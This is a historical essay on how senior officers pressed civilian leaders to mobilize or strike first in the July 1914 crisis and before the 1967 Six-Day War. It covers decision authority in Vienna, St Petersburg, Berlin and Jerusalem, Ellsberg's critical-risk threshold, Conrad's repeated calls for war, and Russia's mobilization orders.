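# Military pressure on civilian leaders to strike first in 1914 and 1967

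## Who could order a first strike in 1914 and 1967?

In July 1914 and in May and June 1967, senior officers pressed their governments to mobilize or attack before waiting made the war harder to win. The first crisis followed a murder in Sarajevo, and most of Europe's great powers were fighting the First World War within five weeks. The second ended on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt, starting the Six-Day War. The officers could warn and argue, but someone else had to give the order. Who gave it, and how much he could learn without asking the officers, differed a good deal between Vienna, St Petersburg, Berlin and Jerusalem. The same division of roles would matter if a government considered attacking a rival state's artificial intelligence project, which strategists have begun to discuss.

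### Preemptive and preventive attack

A first strike is the opening attack of a war, whatever the motive. A state launches a preemptive strike to hit first when it believes the enemy is about to attack. It starts a preventive war because it expects to fight later on worse terms if it waits, usually against a rival that is growing stronger. The RAND Corporation study *Striking First* (2006) describes preemption as attacking first rather than second, and prevention as fighting sooner rather than later. International law generally accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence and usually condemns a preventive one, so governments have a reason to call their attacks preemptive.

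The US Department of Defense reserved the term "preemptive" for cases with "incontrovertible evidence" of an imminent enemy attack. *Striking First* rejects that definition as too narrow, because a state that hits an enemy who merely seems likely to attack has the same motive.

Preemptive wars are rare on either definition. *Striking First* cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who counted only three since 1815: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea, and the Six-Day War. The First World War is the most doubtful case. German leaders had a preventive motive, since they feared that Russia would soon be too strong to beat. Once the crisis was under way, they also had the preemptive motive of wanting to move before their enemies did. Some scholars would drop 1914 from the list because they think the great powers were mainly keeping promises to allies.

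### Why German mobilization meant war

The continental powers could not fight a major war in 1914 with their peacetime armies alone. They first had to mobilize, which meant calling up reserves and moving the army to its war positions. Mobilization could be partial, covering only some military districts, or general, covering all of them. For Russia the choice was political as well as technical, because a partial mobilization could leave out the districts facing Germany.

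The general staff wrote the timetables. This body of senior officers prepares war plans and advises the government on them. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, armies elsewhere copied the methods of Prussia's general staff because of the prestige it won in the wars of German unification. In Germany, the general staff set strategy, drew up a mobilization plan every year and had to keep the army ready for war.

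German planners expected to face France in the west and Russia in the east, and doubted that they could beat both at once. They counted on Russia mobilizing slowly. Under the Schlieffen Plan, named after an earlier chief of staff, the army would defeat France quickly and then turn east before the Russians were ready. Pausing after mobilization would have lost this head start, so the plan required the army to attack as soon as it mobilized. Van Evera (1984) describes the plan as envisaging rapid and decisive attacks on Belgium, France and Russia.

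By 1914 Germany had no other war plan, because Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, had cancelled the alternative deployment against Russia the year before. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* points out that this left Germany unable to fight Russia without fighting France first. The railway timetable for the remaining plan therefore turned a quarrel over Serbia into an invasion of Belgium. Germany ordered mobilization on 1 August, and its troops crossed the Belgian frontier on 4 August.

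Russia's army needed weeks to assemble for an attack, so diplomats could keep talking in the meantime. Tsar Nicholas II and his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, insisted that mobilizing did not commit Russia to war. According to Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*, this was true of Russia, but the two men seem to have wrongly believed it was also true of Germany.

Israel in 1967 was closer to the Russian case. It mobilized, then waited roughly three weeks before attacking, a time Israelis remember as the waiting period. It could not have waited indefinitely, because the reservists were also the country's workforce. Israel's Ministry of Defense notes in *The "Waiting Period"* that their long absence strained the economy so much that the army sent some of them home.

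### Who held the authority

Civilian control means that political leaders, not officers, decide whether and when to use force. 1914-1918-online's *Civilian and Military Power* (2015) finds that ultimate authority rested with civilians in all the leading states of 1914. This is true of France and Britain but describes the three eastern empires less well, because their monarchs had sweeping powers over war and their war ministers were serving officers. Chiefs of staff usually outranked those ministers. According to the same article, all three emperors deferred to their generals on military questions during the crisis.

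In Austria-Hungary the right to declare war belonged to the emperor, Franz Joseph, who acted on the advice of the common ministerial council. The council existed because the empire was two states, Austria and Hungary, that shared a monarch, a foreign policy and a main army. Its members were the joint ministers for foreign affairs, war and finance, and the two prime ministers. The emperor was supposed to preside, but he stayed away throughout July 1914 and the foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, took the chair. Franz Joseph set two conditions for war, German support and Hungarian approval, and the second gave Hungary's prime minister, István Tisza, something close to a veto. The chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, attended only two of the council's meetings that month.

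In Russia only the Tsar could declare war, and he could also stop his army by order. On 29 July he ordered general mobilization, then revoked it that evening. But his ministers had already reached most of the decisions he proclaimed, and all the ministers were civilians except the two who ran the army and the navy. The Duma, Russia's parliament, had little power and could not even use the budget to make the army smaller.

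Germany's arrangement was the most lopsided. Kaiser Wilhelm II chose the chancellor, the Prussian war minister and the chief of the general staff without consulting anyone. Mombauer explains in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* that the Kaiser could declare war, but needed the chancellor's countersignature. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg could therefore refuse to sign, but he had no command over the army, because the Kaiser's separate "power to command" served to keep civilians out of it. Moltke, the chief of the general staff, did not control the whole army either. He shared control with the war ministry, the corps commanders and the Kaiser's own military cabinet, and a man's influence ultimately depended on his standing with Wilhelm.

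How much Bethmann knew about the war plan is harder to settle. 1914-1918-online's *Civilian and Military Power (Germany)* (2020) faults the general staff for not properly informing civilian leaders before the war. But the encyclopedia's article on war planning stresses that the political leadership explicitly approved the operational planning and so submitted to the soldiers voluntarily. Both could be right if the civilians approved an outline and never pressed for the details.

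Israel had no commander-in-chief. Yaacov Lozowick, who published extracts from the secret transcripts of 1967 in *Tablet*, writes that the army answered to the cabinet, where the prime minister had one vote like every other minister. A smaller security cabinet usually supervised the army, but for exceptional decisions the prime minister could declare the whole cabinet to be that committee. The chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, often attended but could not vote. Levi Eshkol was both prime minister and defence minister until the start of June, so he oversaw Rabin and would also have to win the cabinet's approval for a war. Sofer recounts in *Eshkol's steel nerves* that when Egyptian forces entered Sinai, Eshkol at first refused Rabin's request to call up the reserves and agreed only to a higher state of alert.

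The ministers took their powers seriously. In January 1967 the army asked for permission to escalate its responses to Syrian fire. The interior minister, Moshe Haim Shapira, objected that only the full cabinet could approve such a change, the health minister wanted to consult his party, and the proposal went no further. When another minister complained that they were second-guessing the generals, Shapira replied, "Micromanaging the military is precisely what this group is for." The cabinet could decide whether Israel went to war, but it had much less say in the war's course after that. According to Tablet, the security cabinet first met more than thirty hours into the war. On 9 June ministers learned that Eshkol and the new defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had already approved an attack on Syria.

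### The two crises by date

The crisis of 1914 moved slowly for more than three weeks and then very fast. On the morning of 30 July a diplomatic settlement seemed within reach, but by five in the afternoon Russia had decreed general mobilization, according to Martel's almost hour-by-hour account of the day in *The month that changed the world* (2014). The dates for the earlier steps come from 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*.

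- **28 June:** Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo.
- **5 July:** Germany promises Austria-Hungary its full support.
- **7 July:** The common ministerial council agrees, over Tisza's objection, to provoke a war with Serbia by means of an ultimatum.
- **23 July:** Austria-Hungary delivers the ultimatum and gives Serbia 48 hours to reply.
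- **26 July:** Russia announces a "period preparatory to war".
- **28 July:** Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia.
- **29 July:** The Tsar orders general mobilization and revokes the order that evening.
- **30 July:** Russia announces partial mobilization at noon and decrees general mobilization at 5 p.m., to take effect the next day.
- **1 August:** Germany mobilizes and declares war on Russia.
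- **3–4 August:** Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany.

The 1967 crisis lasted just over three weeks. Most of its dates appear in the transcripts, and Jewish Virtual Library's *Six-Day War* gives the date the United Nations force withdrew.

- **14 May:** Egypt begins to move troops into Sinai.
- **20 May:** The United Nations force that had separated the two armies withdraws.
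- **22–23 May:** Egypt closes the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israeli ministers treat this as a cause for war but grant an American request for 48 hours of diplomacy.
- **26 May:** Israel has by now mobilized most of its reserves.
- **28 May:** The government decides to go on waiting, and Eshkol defends the decision before the general staff.
- **1 June:** Eshkol forms a government of national unity and gives up the defence ministry to Dayan.
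- **2 June:** The ministers hear the general staff in its war room, a meeting that the historian Ami Gluska describes as an incisive clash.
- **4 June:** The cabinet votes for war and leaves the details to Eshkol and Dayan.
- **5 June:** Israel attacks Egypt.

### A simple rule for striking first

The choice that these leaders faced has a structure that a little arithmetic can bring out. Let W be the value of continued peace, F the value of striking first, S the value of being struck first, and p the chance that the enemy attacks. A leader who waits gets S with probability p and W otherwise, which is worth pS + (1 − p)W on average. A leader who strikes gets F either way. Striking first therefore looks better when

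p > (W − F) / (W − S)

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg derived this threshold for American and Soviet decisions about nuclear attack and called it the "critical risk". He thought the scheme helped people ask useful questions, but warned against expecting answers from it. The numbers that follow are illustrations for the same purpose, with losses in arbitrary units.

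Set W at 0, F at −40 and S at −100. The threshold is 40 / 100, so striking first looks better once the leader puts the chance of an enemy attack above 40 per cent. Changing F or S moves the threshold a long way:

| F (striking first) | S (being struck first) | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | −100 | 40% |
| −20 | −100 | 20% |
| −70 | −100 | 70% |
| −40 | −200 | 20% |
| −40 | −50 | 80% |

Suppose a general staff persuades its prime minister that the losses from attacking would be half what he had thought (F = −20) and the losses from being attacked would be twice what he had thought (S = −200). The threshold for striking first drops from 40 per cent to 10. A risk of enemy attack between those two figures, which he would have tolerated before, now looks like a reason for war, even though nobody has produced any new evidence about what the enemy intends.

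Ellsberg worried about forces that are both powerful and easy to destroy, because they widen the gap between F and S. His example was nuclear missiles on fixed, unprotected sites. In 1967, air forces parked on open runways were also powerful and easy to destroy. On 21 May, two weeks before the war, the minister Yisrael Galili asked how Israel's air force could be sure of knocking out Egypt's before Egypt attacked it.

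For a preventive war, p becomes the chance that war will come later anyway, and S becomes the value of fighting that later war on worse terms. German fears about Russia's growth in 1914 fit this version, in which leaders look years ahead instead of days.

The rule treats the decision as a single choice, but officers in both crises usually argued about timing. They said each day of waiting would bring a military loss, which in the rule means that F gets worse each day. If F slips from −40 today to −42 tomorrow, and the enemy is sure not to attack in between, waiting a day is still worthwhile as long as diplomacy has at least about a 5 per cent chance of settling the matter by then. A real loss from delay can therefore be a weak argument for attacking at once. It becomes a strong one when the daily loss is large, when the talks are making no progress, or when the enemy might strike overnight.

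A leader depends on officers for much of the information in this sum. Officers know how many aircraft would survive a surprise attack and how long the reserves would take to reach the front, so they largely supply the estimates of F and S. They also strongly influence the estimate of p. In Israel, the head of military intelligence, a general, briefed the cabinet on what the Arab armies were preparing. Ambassadors and foreign ministers can give a second opinion on an enemy's intentions, but they can seldom check a claim about its deployments.

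The value of p also changes while the leaders deliberate. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational opponents could end up at war because each came to fear the other's fear. Officers may recommend mobilization as a precaution, because it makes being struck first less disastrous, but it may also give the other side a reason to strike.

Politicians have better sources of their own for W and for the political share of F. *Striking First* counts foreign reactions and support at home among the benefits and drawbacks of attacking, and these can outweigh a military advantage. German leaders in 1914 wanted Russia to proclaim general mobilization first, because they expected that even the Social Democrats would then vote for war credits. In 1967, Israel's ministers spent much of the waiting period trying to establish what Washington would tolerate.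 On the night of 27 May, they discussed the report that their foreign minister, Abba Eban, had brought back from his talks abroad almost until dawn.

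## Why did Austria-Hungary accept Conrad's case for war only in 1914?

Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf became chief of Austria-Hungary's general staff on 18 November 1906. According to 1914-1918-online, Archduke Franz Ferdinand liked his efforts to modernize the army and used his influence with the emperor to get him the post. For more than seven years Conrad asked for a preventive war, usually against Serbia and sometimes against Italy, and the emperor and his ministers kept turning him down. In July 1914 they agreed to fight Serbia within weeks. Conrad's advice had barely changed, so it cannot be the main reason they agreed.

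### Conrad's argument

Conrad believed that a state that only tried to keep what it had would lose it. In *Conrad von Hötzendorf and the "Smoking Gun"*, Dornik connects this view with social Darwinism, a common belief among officers of the time that nations, like species, struggle for existence. In a memorandum of 15 November 1911, Conrad told Emperor Franz Joseph that a country surrounded by potential enemies could hardly be ready to fight several of them at once, so it should pick them out early and defeat them "one after the other".

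Conrad's memoirs, *Aus meiner Dienstzeit 1906-1918* (1922), reprint his memorandum of 20 January 1913, which sets out his case against Serbia. He argued that a strong, independent Serbia would draw away the empire's South Slavs, and with them its Adriatic coast, and would tie down a good part of the army in any wider war. Serbia's recent victories over the Ottoman Empire had also hurt Austria-Hungary's prestige and, he feared, its officers' morale. He thought the best remedy was to defeat Russia, Serbia's protector. If Germany would not join in that, he wanted Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia alone, mobilizing on 1 March and fighting by mid-March. He believed the chances of success would fall the longer it waited.

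He supported this with a forecast of army strengths. Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy and Romania would have 197 divisions, and France, Russia, Britain and their Balkan partners would have 216. But he had counted Bulgaria's 24 divisions as hostile, although the same memorandum proposed offering Bulgaria part of Serbia to stay neutral. With Bulgaria neutral, his side would have led by 197 to 192. He had also counted Italy's 35 divisions as friendly while calling Italy unreliable, and without them the deficit would have been far larger. In 1915 Italy attacked Austria-Hungary, and Bulgaria entered the war on Austria-Hungary's side. Nobody in 1913 could have told from such a table whether time was on Austria-Hungary's side.

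Conrad had distrusted Italy, formally an ally, for years. After the war he still insisted that Austria-Hungary should have fought Italy in 1909 or 1910, and Serbia much earlier, as Fried reports in *Mitteilungen des Österreichischen Staatsarchivs* (2007).

Much of this evidence comes from Conrad's memoirs, which he wrote to defend his record. Dornik warns that Conrad left things out and sometimes altered the documents he cited. The printed versions of his letters to and from Moltke, his German counterpart, are more reliable. Stone (1966), in *Moltke-Conrad*, compared them with the originals in Vienna and found only a few trivial omissions.

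### Who refused him, and why

Conrad's first big chance came in October 1908, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ottoman provinces it had occupied for thirty years. Serbia wanted them too and protested for months, and Conrad hoped to use the quarrel to start a war. He argued that Russia, France and Italy were not ready and that Britain would not want to fight (Rauchensteiner, 2014, *The First World War*). The foreign minister, Alois Lexa von Aehrenthal, replied several times that an offensive war was out of the question, and was sure that the emperor and the heir would agree. Serbia backed down in March 1909, and Austria-Hungary kept the provinces without a war. Conrad thought Aehrenthal had thrown away the best opportunity the empire would ever get.

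Conrad kept bringing up 1908 afterwards. When Italy went to war with the Ottoman Empire in 1911, he wanted to attack Italy while it was busy. By then, according to Dornik, he had turned both the emperor and Franz Ferdinand against him. Franz Joseph dismissed him at the end of the year, and 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Austria-Hungary)* (2016) attributes the dismissal to Conrad overstepping his authority. Foreign policy was Aehrenthal's responsibility. Conrad may also have repeated himself so often that people stopped listening. His letters to Moltke often contradicted Aehrenthal's policy, yet Stone found no sign that Aehrenthal objected to them, and assumes that he eventually stopped reading them.

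Conrad was out of office for a year. In the autumn of 1912, Serbia and its allies drove the Ottomans out of most of the Balkans. A larger war seemed close, and Emperor Franz Joseph reappointed Conrad in December. The emperor then disappointed Conrad by refusing to take further military steps. Leopold Berchtold, who had succeeded Aehrenthal as foreign minister, supported the emperor's refusal.

On 9 January 1913 Conrad told Berchtold that "Russia must be overthrown", according to Mental Floss' *Conrad Urges War Against Serbia*. His long memorandum followed on 20 January. He added a postscript on 25 January, because a sudden political change in Constantinople seemed likely to draw Russia into Asia and offer a new opening.

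Accounts of Conrad often mention that he called for war 25 times. The figure comes from the historian Hew Strachan's *The First World War* (2001), which counts his proposals for war against Serbia between 1 January 1913 and 1 January 1914. It leaves out his appeals in other years and his plans against Italy. Conrad repeatedly made the same recommendation, so the 25 proposals don't represent 25 separate crises. They are also easy to count because he liked to put his views in writing. In his memoirs he explains that he preferred writing to the busy foreign minister over talking to him, partly because a letter always left a document behind.

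Franz Ferdinand had supported Conrad's career but opposed the war Conrad wanted, because he expected it to bring in Russia. "Don't let yourself be influenced by Conrad—ever!" he wrote to Berchtold in the summer of 1913, in a letter quoted in Mental Floss' *Franz Ferdinand Opposes War with Serbia*. That autumn he criticized Conrad so hurtfully at the army manoeuvres that Conrad offered to resign. The archduke refused because he thought the post should not change hands three times in two years, but most people assumed Conrad would soon move to another job.

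In October 1913 the government came close to using force. Serbian troops had entered Albania, a state the great powers had just created, and would not leave. Conrad wanted a war that would end with Serbia inside the empire. Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, objected vehemently because he wanted no more territory. The joint finance minister, Leon Biliński, also opposed it, although he expected a war with Serbia sooner or later. Franz Joseph was willing to use force if he had a sound legal basis. Berchtold suggested seizing Šabac, a Serbian town just across the border, and holding it until Serbia gave way. According to Rauchensteiner, Conrad saw no use in this and answered that "either we want war or we don't". Berchtold sent an ultimatum, Germany declared its support, and Serbia withdrew.

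By the end of 1913 the emperor, Berchtold and Biliński no longer objected to force in principle. Their remaining objections concerned the occasion, the aims or the state of the army, and might not apply in a different crisis.

### What changed after Sarajevo

Franz Ferdinand's murder in June 1914 gave the government a grievance that other monarchies could understand. It also removed the man who had argued most strongly against risking a war with Russia, and probably saved Conrad's job.

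Berchtold had been pursuing a diplomatic solution until that week. On 24 June his officials finished a draft memorandum on how to improve the empire's position in the Balkans with German help. After the murder they revised it slightly and used it to ask Germany for support in a confrontation with Serbia. Rauchensteiner attributes the change largely to disappointment. Berchtold had hoped for an agreement with Serbia, felt humiliated when that hope collapsed, and did not want to look weak again. He had also seen Serbia yield to a threat in 1913 without becoming any friendlier. Within two days of the murder, Conrad and the war minister, Alexander von Krobatin, pressed him for military action. Berchtold summed up Conrad's advice as "Krieg, Krieg, Krieg" (war, war, war), but Berchtold would not act without German support.

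Berchtold had little idea what Germany would do. The Kaiser had not come to the archduke's funeral, and the German ambassador had no instructions and was reserved. Berchtold therefore sent a senior aide, Alexander Hoyos, to Berlin with the revised memorandum and a letter from Franz Joseph. On 5 July Wilhelm II told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that Germany would stand by its ally even if Russia intervened. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg confirmed this the next day, and both men advised acting soon. Stone cites the historian Luigi Albertini, who called the ambassador's telegram of 6 July "one of the most damning documents on German responsibility for the war". Germany had also backed Austria-Hungary in 1913, to deter the other powers from intervening, but in 1914 it promised support in advance and encouraged an attack.

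The common ministerial council met on 7 July. Rauchensteiner finds that by then every minister except Tisza considered war settled and was deciding only when to start it. On 1 July Tisza had warned the emperor against war, and he still opposed a surprise attack. He insisted on making demands first and, unlike the majority, wanted Serbia to be able to accept them. Conrad joined for part of the meeting and answered questions about the army.

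Tisza gave way on 14 July. Rauchensteiner, following Stone and the historian F. R. Bridge, treats the result of Hoyos's mission as a key reason. Refusing would now have meant rebuffing Germany as well as his own colleagues. In return, the council agreed on 19 July that Austria-Hungary would not annex large parts of Serbia. Such annexation had been his objection to Conrad's plans in 1913. According to the minutes reproduced by WWI Today, Conrad also asked the ministers that day to hurry because of reports that Serbian troops were already moving.

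### Berchtold in a hurry, Conrad asking for time

For years Conrad had warned that delay would ruin the empire's chances, but when the government was finally willing to fight, his army was not ready. Many soldiers were on harvest leave until 25 July, and calling them back early would have disrupted the food supply and the railway timetable and alerted the rest of Europe. Berchtold also wanted to wait until the French president had finished a visit to Russia.

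Berchtold at first planned only to break off diplomatic relations if Serbia gave no satisfactory reply within 48 hours. On 23 July, when the demands went out, he telegraphed his envoy in Belgrade that the word "ultimatum" was not quite correct, because war would not immediately follow the deadline. The telegram appears in the Austro-Hungarian foreign ministry's *Diplomatische Aktenstücke zur Vorgeschichte des Krieges 1914* (1923). Three days later he wanted to declare war at once. In an exchange that Yellin reproduces, and that originates in Conrad's memoirs, Berchtold asked Conrad when he wanted the declaration. Conrad said on about 12 August, when operations could begin. Berchtold answered that the diplomatic situation would not hold that long.

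By Rauchensteiner's account, Berchtold gave Franz Joseph the declaration of war to sign on 26 July and told him that Serbia's reply might still lead to mediation, which Berchtold wanted to prevent. Germany was pressing for speed for the same reason. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July, which Stone identifies as only the first day of mobilization against Serbia. The invasion began on 12 August, as Conrad had predicted.

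Both men worried about delay, but for different reasons. Conrad did not want to be formally at war for two weeks before he could attack. Berchtold thought that in those two weeks Britain or another power might talk Austria-Hungary out of fighting. After the war Conrad wrote that "every day of waiting lessened the chance for success", which is hard to reconcile with what he said on 26 July.

### How much did Conrad cause?

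Conrad gave much the same advice in 1909, 1912, 1913 and 1914, but the government acted on it only in 1914, so his pressure alone cannot explain why war came when it did. Even in July 1914, the ministers departed from his advice. He wanted to mobilize immediately after Franz Ferdinand's murder, but they sent demands first. He then wanted to declare war later than they did. Franz Joseph had refused him in 1912, but Rauchensteiner judges that by late July 1914 the emperor himself wanted war.

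Conrad still mattered because he shaped the ministers' options. In 1913 he had dismissed the one limited operation that Berchtold proposed. In 1914 the army offered only a full invasion of Serbia, which took over two weeks to prepare. He also reassured the council on its most important military question, which was what would happen if Russia entered the war.

By Stone's figures, the army had 28½ infantry divisions to face Russia, eight to face Serbia, and a swing group of twelve that could go to either front. Conrad told the ministers on 7 July that he could attack Serbia and still turn the swing group against Russia, provided he knew by the fifth day of mobilization that Russia would fight. He had made a similar promise in the memorandum of January 1913. Conrad asked for his answers to be left out of the minutes, but Stone notes that Berchtold's papers confirm the account in Conrad's memoirs.

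Stone counts 1 August as the fifth day. On 31 July, after Russia had ordered general mobilization and Moltke had urged Conrad to concentrate on the Russian front, the head of the army's railway section said that redirecting the trains would be a catastrophe. The swing group went on to the Serbian border, and its main force did not start leaving for the Russian front until 18 August. Stone doubts that the railways were the obstacle, since the war plans had allowed for such a switch since 1909. He thinks it not unlikely that some staff officers wanted to see Serbia destroyed and arranged the technical details to suit that aim. The ministers could not have tested Conrad's promise on 7 July. If he had told them that attacking Serbia might leave the Russian front twelve divisions short for most of August, Tisza would have had a much stronger case for waiting.

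## Who persuaded the Tsar to order general mobilization?

On the afternoon of 30 July 1914, Foreign Minister Sergei Sazonov, a civilian, persuaded Tsar Nicholas II to mobilize the whole Russian army. Around midday, the Tsar had refused the same request from his generals by telephone. For most of the previous week, Sazonov had supported only a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. Staff officers argued that this would wreck a general mobilization if Russia later needed one. By 29 July Sazonov agreed, and he took their technical case to the Tsar the next day.

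Most of the detail comes from two men. Baron Moritz Schilling ran the foreign ministry's chancellery and oversaw a diary of its business, the fullest record of what Sazonov did each day. But Schilling worked for Sazonov and knew what happened inside the palace only from him. General Sergei Dobrorolsky headed the general staff's mobilization section and handled the orders himself. Tarasov (2023), in *Мобилизация как провокация* ("Mobilization as provocation"), explains that Dobrorolsky wrote his memoir in exile after the Russian civil war. A German edition appeared in 1922, during the quarrel over who had caused the war, and Dobrorolsky later remarked that the foreign press had seized on his evidence for polemics.

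### The ministers choose a threat

Sazonov was thinking about mobilization before the ministers had met to discuss the crisis. On the morning of 24 July, having just read Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, he met the British ambassador, George Buchanan, at the French embassy. Buchanan asked whether Russia was contemplating war. According to Young's *Ambassador George Buchanan and the July Crisis*, Sazonov replied that the Council of Ministers would have to decide, but he thought Russia "would at any rate have to mobilise". The French ambassador, Maurice Paléologue, indicated to Buchanan that France would fight beside Russia if the alliance required it.

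The council met that afternoon. The main account of the debate was written years later by the finance minister, Peter Bark. He recalled Sazonov saying that Germany had taken Russia's earlier concessions for weakness, and that another retreat would cost Russia its standing in the Balkans without securing peace for long. Alexander Krivoshein, the agriculture minister and probably the most influential man in the room, admitted that the army had not finished rearming. He did not want war, but he thought that caution had failed to placate Germany and that the Russian public would not forgive another surrender. The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, also conceded that rearmament was incomplete, but he accepted a firmer line. If Bark remembered correctly, two civilians argued for taking a risk, and Sukhomlinov, the soldier, did little more than go along with them.

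The council's official journal records decisions but not speeches. The translation in World War I Document Archive's *Russian Memorandum of Advice to Serbia* (1914) lists five decisions. The ministers agreed to ask for more time for Serbia, and to advise the Serbs to entrust their fate to the great powers rather than resist an invasion they could not repel. They authorized the war and navy ministers to ask the Tsar for permission to mobilize the fleet and four military districts (Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan) "according to the progress of events". The war minister was to build up stores, and the finance minister was to reduce Russian funds in Germany and Austria.

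The ministers had meant only the Black Sea fleet. According to a note by the council's secretary, the Tsar added "Baltic" in his own hand. Germany, unlike Austria-Hungary, had a Baltic coast, so his addition made the measure look less like a warning to Vienna alone.

The next day Nicholas approved the plan in principle and agreed to early preparatory measures. Historians still dispute how extensive these were, but Tarasov cites work by Anthony Heywood and Bruce Menning, who found no orders on 24 or 25 July to move units towards the frontier, and no such movements by rail.

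### The staff's objection

Nikolai Yanushkevich had been chief of the general staff only since March. On 24 July he told Dobrorolsky to bring him the material for a partial mobilization, and Dobrorolsky answered that there was none. Frantz summarizes his reasons in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914*. The staff had planned only for mobilizing the whole army, so it would have to improvise a new deployment against Austria-Hungary. The partial mobilization also left out the Warsaw district because it bordered Germany, but the district bordered Austrian Galicia too, and without it Russia would leave Galicia's whole northern frontier uncovered.

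Frantz, a German military archivist, adds two difficulties. First, many units from the Moscow and Kazan districts were supposed to assemble in the Warsaw district, which would not be mobilizing. Second, other districts drew their reservists from the Moscow and Kazan districts. A man living near Moscow might belong to a regiment in Poland. If the army called him up for the partial mobilization and sent him south, his own regiment would be a man short when it mobilized.

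The quartermaster general, Yuri Danilov, responsible for the war plans, returned to the capital on 26 July and took the same view. He later described partial mobilization as an improvisation in a field where everything depended on exact calculation. Together the two officers persuaded Yanushkevich. By the evening of 29 July, diplomats had heard the argument. An official of the foreign ministry told Paléologue that a partial mobilization was possible "only at the price of dislocating the entire machinery of general mobilization". In the extract from the ambassador's record published as *russian mobilization*, the fear was that if Russia mobilized thirteen corps against Austria-Hungary and Germany entered the war the next day, Russia could not defend its frontiers in Poland and opposite East Prussia.

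The historian Sean McMeekin accepts that partial mobilization was technically impossible, citing Dobrorolsky and Vladimir Kokovtsov, the prime minister who had opposed a similar plan in November 1912. But Tarasov points out that in the second version of his account, published in Moscow in 1929, Dobrorolsky wrote that the four districts could have mobilized without delay, and that catastrophe would have come only if a general mobilization had to follow.

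The officers were right that switching from partial to general mobilization would be dangerous, and Frantz's details about reservists and assembly areas show why. But whether Russia would need to switch depended on what Germany did, and staff officers had no special knowledge of that. Dobrorolsky thought war with both Germany and Austria-Hungary was the most likely outcome because their alliance was so close. This was a reasonable political forecast, but the Tsar and his ministers received it as part of a technical judgment about railways and reservists.

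The officers also said much less about the consequences of general mobilization than about the risks of mobilizing too little. Frantz objects that the general staff must have known Germany could respond to general mobilization only by opening hostilities at once. He had a national interest in saying so, but Germany's war plan supports his claim.

The difficulty was also temporary. According to Dobrorolsky, the staff expected to have a system by the end of 1914 that would let each district mobilize separately. A few months later, the Tsar might have had the option his ministers thought they were choosing on 24 July. The partial mobilization was in force for about eighteen hours before the general one replaced it, which was too short to test the staff's prediction.

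### 29 July: an order signed and stopped

Dobrorolsky counted Sazonov among the optimists until 28 July, the day Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Sazonov then told Yanushkevich that a general war was unavoidable and that Russia should no longer delay mobilizing. That evening the staff prepared two orders for the Tsar to sign, one for partial mobilization and one for general mobilization.

The next morning Yanushkevich handed Dobrorolsky the general order, signed by the Tsar, which named 30 July as the first day of mobilization. Dobrorolsky still needed the signatures of three ministers and spent most of the day collecting them. He found the interior minister, Nikolai Maklakov, praying in his study. The navy minister, Ivan Grigorovich, could not believe the order and said the fleet was in no condition to fight Germany. The historian Dominic Lieven uses these visits to show how hard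 the decision was for Russia's leaders, although Dobrorolsky is the only source for them.

Sazonov, meanwhile, received two pieces of bad news. During a conversation with the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, he heard by telephone that Belgrade was under fire. He became too agitated to continue, according to a report from the Bavarian envoy in Dirr's *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler Schuldspruch* (1925). The German ambassador, Friedrich von Pourtalès, also brought a warning from Berlin about Russia's military measures. *The First World War* describes this as almost an ultimatum, and the official who visited Paléologue that night said that Pourtalès's tone had made the government decide to act. But in a seven o'clock telegram, also in Dirr's collection, the Bavarian envoy reported that Sazonov and Pourtalès had held a "friendly exchange" about the German chancellor's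 statement. If Dobrorolsky is right that he already had the signed order that morning, the warning cannot have been what first led the Tsar to consider general mobilization.

The foreign ministry diary puts the decision later than Dobrorolsky does. It describes a conference that evening at which Sazonov, Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich agreed that Russia would probably have to fight Germany and should not risk a partial mobilization first. They reported this to Nicholas by telephone, and he consented. Both accounts can be true if he signed the order in the morning so that it would be ready, and released it in the evening.

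At about half past nine Dobrorolsky was at the telegraph office, ready to send the order for general mobilization, when Yanushkevich rang and told him to stop. The Kaiser had telegraphed that Russian military measures would endanger his attempt to mediate, and Nicholas had changed his mind. The order for partial mobilization went out around midnight instead. According to Yanushkevich, the Tsar said that the army's representatives had done everything in their power to bring about general mobilization, but that he had decided against it and took the whole responsibility on himself.

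Testimony at Sukhomlinov's 1917 trial suggested that he and Yanushkevich had ignored the Tsar that night and let general mobilization continue behind his back. *Rußlands Mobilmachung*, a 1919 Berlin publication of material from the German general staff, credits the trial with making the story of the order public. Dobrorolsky expressly denied that the generals had deceived the Tsar, and their behaviour supports him. They spent the next morning begging Nicholas for general mobilization, which makes little sense if they had already started it.

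One awkward piece of evidence is a telegram Yanushkevich sent to Warsaw on 29 July, saying that 30 July would be announced as the first day of general mobilization. Frantz thinks he was only giving the districts notice while Dobrorolsky collected signatures. But at Grodno, near the German frontier, General Scheidemann began to mobilize his corps on 30 July, presumably because he had received the same notice. Frantz could not show that anyone in St Petersburg had wanted him to.

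### 30 July: the telephone and the audience

The cancellation dismayed the civilians as well as the soldiers. According to the diary, Sazonov and Krivoshein discussed it by telephone that morning, and Krivoshein asked to see the Tsar but was told he was too busy. Sazonov then joined Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich. The two generals telephoned Nicholas at Peterhof in turn and asked him to restore the general order. He refused and said the conversation was over. Yanushkevich just managed to say that the foreign minister was in the room and wanted to speak to him.

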